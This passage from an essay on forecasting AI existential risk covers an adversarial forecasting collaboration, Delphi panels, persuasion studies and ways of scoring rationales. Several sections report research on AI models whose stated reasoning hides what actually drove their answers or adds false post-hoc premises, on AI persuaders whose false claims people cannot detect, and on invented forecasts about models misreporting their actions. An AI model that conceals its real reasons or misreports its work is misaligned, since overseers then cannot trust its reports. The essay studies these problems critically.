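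The third explanation is that the two groups expected different things in the longer term. Both thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, defined as extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics put this at 30% and the worried group at 40%. However, the worried group's median forecast for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

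This suggests that the sceptics expected similar dangers but much later, although the numbers don't fit that account perfectly. If the sceptics' 30% reflected a constant risk over a thousand years, the chance of severe harm before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. So they must expect either that most of the danger will come after 2100 or that most of the harm will fall short of existential catastrophe. The 30% and 40% also combine probabilities for separate outcomes, so the unpacking effect described earlier may have made both totals too high, which would make the agreement less meaningful.

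The dispute about risk before 2100 isn't mainly about whether a few people in remote places would survive. Even when the question didn't require extinction, the worried group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

Many sceptics still considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, since both are "too damn high". If other sceptics agree, the two sides may be closer on policy than in their forecasts.

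The last explanation is a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They expected AI much more capable than people to threaten humanity in a similar way. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

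A commenter on the institute's summary objected that nobody knew whether the worried group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only on AI might be special pleading. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with history have to explain in several steps why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point out that nothing like it has happened before. This seems to explain why one side's arguments are longer, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

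### Three ways to read the result

The lack of movement may mean that the arguments for high risk are weak. One commenter took an argument's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records as a very strong signal that it can't overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. The commenter would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all moved to even 1% or 2%. The commenter also thought the worried group was more likely to be biased, because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake.

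But evidence of superforecasters' skill comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and several of the worried participants also had strong records on short-range questions. The sceptics' arguments failed to persuade the worried group too, so the same reasoning would count against the sceptics, though less strongly if they have better records. The result is some evidence that neither side had an overwhelming argument, but much weaker evidence about which side was closer to the truth.

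People may also have been rational to keep their forecasts. To go from 0.1% to 20%, someone needs evidence that is about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and arguments they already know don't provide that. If the superforecasters had heard most of the arguments before, as Schwarz suspected, then people reasoning well in their position would change their forecasts only slightly.

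This defence has a limit, because informed disagreement is also evidence. By the rule for conditional forecasts in the previous section, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance that the worried group's 20% is right. That is very little for a view held by people whose arguments she has studied for 80 hours, unless she has strong reasons to distrust their judgement. Someone at 20% faces no such limit and could give the sceptics an even chance of being right, as long as she would otherwise put the risk at 40%.

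Finally, the stated reasons may not be what the forecasts rest on. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that people's forecasts come partly from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. If so, refuting a stated reason would not change the forecast. A highly informative crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which fits this explanation but could also reflect sensible trust in those people's judgement. Three worried participants lowered their forecasts when governments started paying attention. This fits the explanation less well, because people should react that way if their forecasts had assumed a weak response.

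The project can't tell the last two readings apart, because someone who already knows every argument and someone who isn't listening will both keep their views. Evidence about which side forecasts better may come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to use the tournament's 2030 questions to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

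### Where the arguments part

A reader can also compare opponents' reasons without bringing the opponents together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's arguments into premises, including unstated ones, and a third combined their results. The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, no one could consistently hold both conclusions.

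The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that the dangers are manageable because AI will develop gradually and people have always found countermeasures to new technology. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and said that there is no second chance with existential risks. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether past countermeasures are relevant to a failure that can't be undone.

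The researchers counted root disagreements to find out what kinds of premises divide the two sides. A root disagreement is one that would remain even if another disagreement were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

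Definitions make up the rest. So the guests disagreed about causes and forecasts far more often than their share of the discussion would suggest, and less often about current facts and values. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in disagreements about AI companions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

One objection is that people often don't state their values. The models had to infer about 42% of the value premises, and they could have missed others. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests that the models represented the conversations accurately. But checking the transcripts can't show whether the guests gave their real reasons. Podcast guests also want to sound reasonable to a large audience, and an argument about causes may sound more reasonable than one about values.

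Koçak and colleagues conclude that new evidence can help with disagreements about forecasts, and research with disagreements about causes. The adversarial collaboration suggests that this will be slow for existential risk, since its participants also disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts but found hardly any evidence due by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The researchers' more modest claim is better supported. By exchanging reasons with people who disagree, a bystander can learn much of what the collaboration showed about the debate without running a two-month project with 22 paid participants.

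### An hour with newcomers

People who haven't heard the arguments before are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares, whose estimates for Carlsmith's premises appeared earlier, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

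Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
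|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The change among the experts amounts to only two people, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this is weak evidence of a trend. The decline from the first row to the third is more convincing. It supports the idea that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views partly because they already knew the arguments.

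The size of the effect is much less certain. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them began at roughly even odds or higher, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% to a similar question. Some may have felt pressure to report a higher number right after the talk, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the measured average change is too high.

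The people who had heard only a little also became more confident, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. They had spent an hour hearing mainly from one side, with a moderator raising objections he didn't necessarily hold. A good sceptical speaker might have lowered the same people's forecasts and made them just as confident. The study shows how easily reasons can change newcomers' forecasts, but not whether those forecasts improved.

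### Delphi panels

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds without knowing who said what. Between rounds they see the others' answers and can revise their own. In some studies they see only the numbers, while in others they also see the reasons. The answers are anonymous so that people don't defer to the most senior person or to the majority.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Five experts give an event chances of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 30%, and the last has seen a test result that the others haven't. If she learns only that the median is 2%, she may doubt her forecast and lower it to 10%. The experts now agree more, but the other four still don't know about the test result. If the event happens, her change will have raised the panel's average squared error from 0.87 to 0.93. Suppose instead that the others read about the test result and each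 move to 10%, while she stays at 30%. Their forecasts are further apart than in the first case, but if the event happens, the panel's error will have fallen to 0.75.

If the test result was misleading and the event doesn't happen, she would have done better to follow the crowd. A smaller spread in the last round therefore isn't by itself evidence of accuracy. To find out what reasons add, researchers would have to give reasons to some panels and only numbers to others, on questions with known outcomes. Forecasters in the IARPA tournament became more accurate after reading justifications from people accountable for their reasoning, which indirectly supports including reasons.

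*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, a three-round Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts gave ratings and reasons, and saw their peers' responses. The researchers wanted to remove disagreements that came only from misunderstood definitions and to bring out the real ones. Because all the experts followed this procedure, the study can't show what the reasons contributed.

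The study's threshold for a catastrophe covered deaths, financial losses and intangible harm such as damage to democracy, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. On average, the panel put the chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5%, assuming nobody takes extra precautions. Two experts who both answered 21.5% might disagree completely about what would happen.

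### Writing and testing together

Opponents can produce something useful without changing their forecasts. Half of the pairs in Scott Alexander's 2019 contest, for example, reached a shared conclusion. That looks far better than the results on AI risk, but the pairs volunteered to write with an opponent and could look up existing evidence on their questions. The AI 2027 forecasters have also published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology". A policymaker can use a statement of common ground to see which measures both sides would support, even if neither side has changed its forecasts.

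Boeree describes a format for live events in *Anti-debate: Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*. Kokotajlo and Ball, a writer on AI policy, first held a conventional debate on whether the government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own, and together they looked for new solutions. Boeree calls the format experimental and asks viewers for suggestions. Attacking one's own position resembles writing down reasons against it, which helped some quiz takers but not lawyers with real cases.

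The clearest recent example of opponents converging comes from psychology. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate that share even more when the faces belong to groups that are also minorities in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted the camps' competing claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the designs, fixed the analysis in advance and ran two experiments. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the groups were also minorities where the participants lived. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses.

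Mellers and colleagues say they didn't compare their method with an adversarial collaboration without AI, or with any other way of resolving disputes. The models may have saved time and made the process seem fairer. But the most obvious reason the two camps converged is that they had agreed on an experiment and then saw its results, which the 22 people arguing about 2100 couldn't do.

### Choosing a format

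If Ana and Ben have only one evening, they could each write down the three best arguments for the other's view and compare lists. This part of the adversarial collaboration takes the least time, and it would reveal any argument that one of them has missed. They should record their forecasts beforehand and, if either forecast changes, write down which argument changed it.

If two people can test part of their disagreement, they should. The example claim about misreporting works because they can agree on the tasks and resolution criteria now and wait for the result. They shouldn't expect the result to settle their main disagreement, but it would show which of them understands AI developers better. A neutral person, or perhaps a language model, could help them word the claim so that neither can reinterpret it later.

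An organisation that wants the views of 50 or more experts can't arrange calls between all of them, so a Delphi study is more practical. The study should collect reasons along with the numbers and publish the forecasts from every round. Readers can then see who changed their forecasts and why, instead of only a final average. If some questions resolve within a year, the organisation can also check whether the revisions made the experts more accurate.

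The choice of speakers matters more for an audience of newcomers than for one of experts, because newcomers change their views so easily. The organisers should invite someone who actually holds the opposing view and survey the audience before and after. If they hold two events, they could reverse the order of the speakers at the second to see how much the audience's views depend on who speaks last.

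Two months of moderated argument are hard to justify if the aim is agreement about 2100. They make more sense if a funder or government wants to know what the two sides disagree about, particularly if a cheaper analysis of their published arguments has left that unclear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, sceptics with a forecast of 0.12% for this century still saw a 30% chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, which could not have been inferred from their forecast for this century alone.

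## Judging the reasons someone else gives

The audience at Harvard raised its estimates after an hour of argument, but nobody could tell whether the new numbers were more accurate. Anyone who reads a rationale for a forecast about 2100 has the same problem. For forecasts whose outcomes are already known, though, researchers can check whether the accurate ones tend to come with recognisable kinds of reasons.

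### Sixty patterns in 55,000 rationales

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied rationales from the IARPA forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. They took the first rationale each forecaster wrote for each yes-or-no question and dropped those of fewer than ten words, many of which were stock phrases. That left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

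The researchers described 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases or oversimplifying, and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, each rationale along with the question and the forecaster's probability. The model scored each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if there was partial evidence of it and 2 if the evidence was clear. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400. The researchers then combined the 60 pattern scores into a single weighted score. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this process for a total of five rounds.

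They measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its squared error with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging her results over a season, relative to other people's results on the same questions. The combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters.

Assume that scores and accuracy both follow bell curves, which is only roughly true. With these numbers, someone who always trusted the higher-scoring of two forecasts would pick the more accurate one about 56% of the time. Someone who chose between two forecasters this way would pick the more accurate one about 67% of the time. Single forecasts are harder to judge because luck plays a large part. Even a sensible forecast of 10% will look bad the one time in ten that the event happens.

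Earlier researchers had only cruder tools, such as counts of words from different categories. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) and a 2022 study led by Karvetski both found that the more accurate forecasters tended to write in the first person. For the 2022 study, researchers also trained a program to detect comparisons with similar past cases, which were among the best signs of an accurate forecaster. When Karvetski and colleagues combined the older measures into a separate score, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters.

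Where a forecaster has a track record, it is still better evidence than the reasons they give. In a test across seasons, forecasters' accuracy in the current season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the previous season and at 0.55 with the scores of their current rationales. For single forecasts, rationale scores had the slightly higher correlation (0.16, compared with 0.13 for past accuracy), but both were low.

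The score is mainly useful for finding bad forecasts. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. In the lowest group, the average squared error was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and in the third-lowest it was 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. When the researchers compared forecasters instead of individual forecasts, accuracy kept improving further up the scale, but the largest gain was again at the bottom. Readers therefore have reason to discount a forecast with a poor rationale, but little reason to prefer an excellent rationale to a decent one.

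### Which patterns went with accuracy

The table shows the weights of some patterns in the combined score. A positive weight means the pattern was associated with accuracy. The two columns use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Pattern in the rationale | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The probability fits the reasons | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Takes account of the time left before the deadline | +0.001 | +0.032 |
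| Agrees with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Speculates about what "could" or "might" happen | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Favours one outcome and cites only evidence for it | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Says that the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |
| Consists mostly of vague generalities | 0 | −0.019 |
| Considers only the current case and no past ones | 0 | −0.027 |
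| The probability doesn't fit the reasons | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |

The most important problem to look for is a mismatch between a forecaster's explanation and their probability, which is also one of the easiest to check. A forecaster who writes that an event is unlikely and then gives it a 60% chance has made a mistake somewhere, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the subject.

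Some of the other weights are harder to interpret. Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive weight, while calling it nearly certain has a negative one, although the two descriptions overlap. The procedure can give overlapping patterns opposite weights that make sense only in combination. Statistical reasoning appeared in 19% of the rationales and was associated with accuracy when considered alone, but its weight is only +0.001 in both columns, possibly because its opposite, ignoring past cases, already accounts for most of the difference.

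The study can't show whether several practices recommended in earlier sections correlate with accuracy, because the researchers excluded patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. The excluded practices include breaking a question into parts, varying the assumptions, stating how confident one is in each part of an argument, and assessing how reliable a source is.

Anyone repeating the exercise with a chatbot should give it the whole list of patterns at once. When Karvetski and colleagues asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, about 40% of its scores changed. When they asked only whether the probability failed to fit the reasons, it found a clear mismatch in 497 of 500 rationales.

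### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a separate platform rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness. They used a five-point scale and a checklist from the tournament's training, and each rationale received about 11 ratings. The correlation between average rating and forecast accuracy was only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the new score on the same rationales.

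The ratings followed length much more closely, with a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy (−0.03). Raters sensibly liked facts and disliked vague generalities, but they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the data. They also often disagreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters' scores for the same rationales.

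The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, because GPT-4o saw the probability and they didn't, so they couldn't notice when it didn't fit the reasons. They were also judging usefulness rather than accuracy. A rationale that contains a new fact can help readers even if its writer drew the wrong conclusion from that fact. In the accountability experiment described earlier, the group with the worst forecasts wrote the justifications that helped readers most.

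The new score may reflect hindsight. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have known how events of 2011 to 2015 turned out and marked down rationales that argued for the wrong outcome. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the score, without changing its weights, to a newer study whose 24 questions resolved in summer 2025. This study had different forecasters, who gave ranges for quantities instead of probabilities for events. Other participants had rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts.

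| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015, rated rationales: new score | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 2011–2015, rated rationales: human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 questions: new score | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2025 questions: human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The score still performed well, so knowledge of the outcomes can't explain most of its success. But for single forecasts, human readers did slightly better than the score this time, and could also tell good forecasts from very good ones. Their ratings again followed length most closely (0.53). The score had a clear advantage only in judging forecasters over many rationales. Someone deciding whether to trust one rationale has no strong reason to prefer the score to the average opinion of several careful readers, though a single reader is less reliable than that average.

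Agreement with human readers is also a weak test of an automatic grader. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that a language model's grades for the reasoning behind AI forecasts differed from people's by an average of less than half a point out of four. This suggests that the model can replace human graders, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts it grades highly are more accurate.

### Using the patterns on forecasts for 2100

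Some of the patterns probably correlated with accuracy because the tournament's questions stayed open for only weeks or months. If a treaty needs six signatures in five weeks, a forecaster who considers the time left will usually lower her probability, and will usually be right to do so. Considering the time left helps much less when the deadline is 2100.

The score could also favour one side of the dispute about AI. It gives negative weight to abstract reasoning, speculating about what could happen and ignoring past cases, so it would probably rate the sceptics' rationales in the adversarial collaboration above those of the worried participants, who relied more on long theoretical arguments. These weights come from questions on which drastic change within months was rarely the right forecast, so a difference in scores would be weak evidence about who is right over 75 years.

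The findings are correlations, so a habit that accurate people have won't necessarily make someone else accurate. In an experiment within the tournament, the organisers randomly gave some new forecasters training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 of them with 199 untrained forecasters. The trained forecasters used more statistical reasoning, facts and recommended practices in their rationales, as they had been taught to, but were about as accurate as the untrained group (−0.12 and −0.13 respectively on the season measure, where higher is better). The trained group did better in the first of the three seasons covered, but the difference could have been due to chance.

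A rationale can show more of the right patterns without the forecast being any better. The forecasters of 2011 to 2015 weren't trying to score well, because the score didn't exist. Now that the list of patterns is public, anyone can have a language model rewrite a rationale to fit it. The patterns will then reflect the writer's editing more than the quality of the forecast. A mismatch between reasons and probability will still be a bad sign, but the lack of one will be weaker evidence of a good forecast.

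### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even an honest writer may not know why she believes what she does. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People may not realise that something they noticed has affected their answer. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people are asked for an explanation, they name whatever seems a plausible cause.

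Suppose a forecaster raises her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 10% in the same week that a colleague she admires quits the field in alarm. When asked why, she cites a new test result, because test results are the kind of evidence that should change a forecast. She isn't lying, but her forecast may stay at 10% even if a reader refutes her interpretation of the result.

Critics replied that people do sometimes know what influenced them, and a reanalysis of one of the original experiments found clear evidence of this. The more useful question is when people's accounts are accurate. Explanations given after a task seem especially unreliable, since a later study found a lot of forgetting or invention in them. So a rationale someone wrote while working out a forecast is probably better evidence of her reasons than one she wrote a month later for publication.

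Stated reasons can be useful even if they aren't the writer's real ones. If a rationale gives a base rate and its source, the reader can check both, and they are equally good evidence whether or not they influenced the writer. But the real reasons matter to someone who wants to change the writer's mind. They also matter to someone who trusts the probability because the stated reasons look careful, since the probability may be based on something else.

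Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its forecast by running the model again with one piece of evidence removed, which is hard to do with a person. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 23% of the cases where removing evidence mattered most, the forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't. How much the forecast changed was only weakly related to how much the reasoning changed (a correlation of 0.22). The reasoning concealed the influence of misleading evidence that the researchers had added much less often, in 2.9% of cases.

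*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a test of the model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that points out bad evidence may still fail to mention the good evidence it used.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also gives evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes supported the answer with false premises, or with true ones from which the answer didn't follow. The questions had known answers, so the results may not fully apply to forecasts.

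To test the reasons an AI gives for a forecast, a reader can remove the supposedly decisive fact from the model's input, run the model several times and see whether the forecast changes. The reader can also check the record of what the model did. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which covers AI forecasts of soccer matches, warns that a rationale's mention of injuries or betting odds doesn't show that they influenced the forecast, or even that the model consulted a source. When models could search the web, 84.5% of their forecasts had a recorded search. A rationale that cites that morning's team news is suspect if no search was recorded.

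### Reasons written to persuade

Some rationales are meant to persuade the reader, and AI systems have become very good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and then discuss it by text with a person or an AI system. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the policies and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI system and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers by 7p.

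The AI systems' advantage seems to come from saying more. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

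When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants also gave their opinions on policy in a live conversation, rather than reading a document and choosing a probability. But the raters in the forecasting tournament rewarded length too, so a long AI-written rationale for a high or low risk would probably seem better than it is.

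A reader who checks a few claims at random can easily miss the false ones. If four of 37 claims are false, checking three will turn up a false one only about 30% of the time. It is better to ask the writer which three claims the forecast depends on most and check those. The reader can ignore the other 34 if removing any of them would leave the forecast unchanged.

### Two rationales, marked up

The example claim and the two rationales below are invented. The claim is that the share of tasks on which a developer's model gives false reports of its actions will be at least two percentage points higher for its 2028 model than for its 2026 model, tested on the same tasks. Both writers give this a 25% chance.

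The first rationale is long and fluent:

> Leading developers have made remarkable progress on honesty in recent years, and there is every reason to expect more. Customers increasingly demand systems they can trust, regulators are watching closely, and no serious company can risk a scandal over misleading AI. Experts widely agree that newer models follow instructions more faithfully and make fewer mistakes than older ones. The developer has also published extensive safety documentation and hired some of the best researchers in the field. Across the industry, companies increasingly treat safety as central to how they build and sell their products. Competition could tempt the developer to cut corners, and more capable models might find subtler ways to mislead people. But on balance, commercial incentives, technical progress and public scrutiny all favor honesty, and the 2028 model will almost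 certainly be more honest than the 2026 one.

The second is half as long:

> An outside tester has run the developer's last five models on one fixed set of tasks. The share of false reports rose by two points or more in one of the four upgrades, so I started with an estimate of 25%. Longer reports may raise the share and honesty training may lower it, so I kept the estimate at 25%. I haven't checked whether the tester counted omissions. If the 2027 model does worse than the 2026 one, I'd raise it to 40%.

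| Rationale | Passage | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Experts widely agree" | Which experts? There is nothing here to look up |
| First | "make fewer mistakes" | The claim is about false reports, not mistakes in general |
| First | "could tempt", "might find" | The only contrary reasons, and they have no visible effect on the forecast |
| First | "almost certain" | Doesn't fit the number. If this were true, the claim would have a chance of a few per cent, not 25% |
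| Second | "one of the four upgrades" | A base rate that anyone can check, but from very few cases. One more rise would have made it 50% |
| Second | "which gives 25%" | Each past case covers one upgrade, but 2026 to 2028 covers two if there is a new model every year |
| Second | "so I left the number alone" | Assumes that the two effects cancel out, without giving a reason |
| Second | "I haven't checked" | Worth checking, because omissions don't count under the resolution criteria |
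| Second | "I'd say 40%" | Says what would change the forecast, but not what she would say otherwise. If she thinks this result is 30% likely, it should be about 19% |

The second rationale has one more note than the first, but a reader can correct its faults, while correcting the first would mean starting again. The five models allow three comparisons across two upgrades, so the reader can look up the tester's results, count how often the share rose by two points across two upgrades, and use the result to replace the 25%.

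## Checking the reasons against what happened

In late 2025 a panel of AI experts forecast that about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have a year's experience or less, and that this share would barely change by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists thought AI would keep junior hiring low, while others pointed to the wider economy. If the share does stay at 7%, both groups will get the same good score, and only checking their reasons could show whether one of them was wrong about the cause.

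The check works only if forecasters wrote their reasons down beforehand. Hindsight bias makes outcomes seem predictable, and people who kept no record can easily falsely remember having had the right reasons. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) sets out a public forecast with reasons. Its writer thought the AI 2027 scenario was badly wrong and looked forward to gloating about it at Christmas 2027, but realised that gloating wouldn't count without a public forecast.

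Even a public forecast can be hard to judge. One of that author's predictions is that "nothing particularly scary happens", and two readers could disagree about whether it came true. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. Another person's forecast was easier to judge. It gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, and none of them did.

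### A record that can be marked

The fictional forecaster who gave the example claim a 35% chance could keep the following record. Everything in the next two tables is invented, including the results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 20 November 2026 |
| Claim | On the same tasks, the share with a false report is at least two points higher for the developer's 2028 model than for its 2026 model |
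| Probability | 35% |
| Crux | Is the 2027 model's share at least one point higher than the 2026 model's? 40% likely. The forecast becomes 50% if yes and 25% if no |
| Review dates | 31 January 2028 for the crux, 31 January 2029 for the claim |
| Changes | None yet. New probabilities go here with a date and a reason, and the old one stays |

Beside each reason she writes a test. On the review date she gives the reason one of three marks, whether or not the claim came true:

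- **Borne out:** what the reason predicted happened, and had the effect she expected.
- **Refuted:** it didn't happen, or it happened without the effect.
- **Untested:** the evidence is missing, or fits other explanations just as well.

Suppose the share rises from 6% to 8.5%, so the claim is true.

| Reason, with the side it supports and its strength | Test | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reports will contain more false statements (true, 5) | Reports get longer, and the longer ones are more often false | Length unchanged | Refuted |
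| Training that rewards finished tasks also rewards convincing claims (true, 4) | Research traces false reports to this training | No research published | Untested |
| The developer will train its models to report failures honestly (false, 6) | The model misreports a smaller share of its failures | Up from 50 of 400 to 75 of 300 | Refuted |
| A more capable model will have fewer failures to misreport (false, 3) | It fails fewer tasks | Down from 400 to 300 | Borne out |

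Her squared error is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42. Someone who had said 80% solely because of longer reports would have an error of 0.04, even though that reason turned out to be wrong. The forecaster also learns that she relied too much on honesty training, where she had only skimmed the research. After a few dozen records, she could also check whether events bear out the reasons she rates 6 more often than those she rates 3. If they don't, her ratings don't help readers judge how strong her reasons are.

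### The persuasion tournament so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament between superforecasters and specialists had known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

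Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there is no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend.

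Both groups underestimated AI on all four of the questions below. Three of them concern benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
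| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on AI, but they also expected more progress in climate technology, where they did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. So the specialists' advantage on AI may come partly from a general optimism about their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

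### Why forecasts about benchmarks missed

Probabilities can't show what a forecaster overlooked. Epoch AI searched the rationales from its survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 for the causes of forecasting errors. The median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the median was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The table shows four questions the forecasters got wrong and applies the rule above to a reason some of them gave.

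| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | A reason forecasters gave | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | Companies will avoid reporting high scores, which suggest an ability to attack | Refuted |
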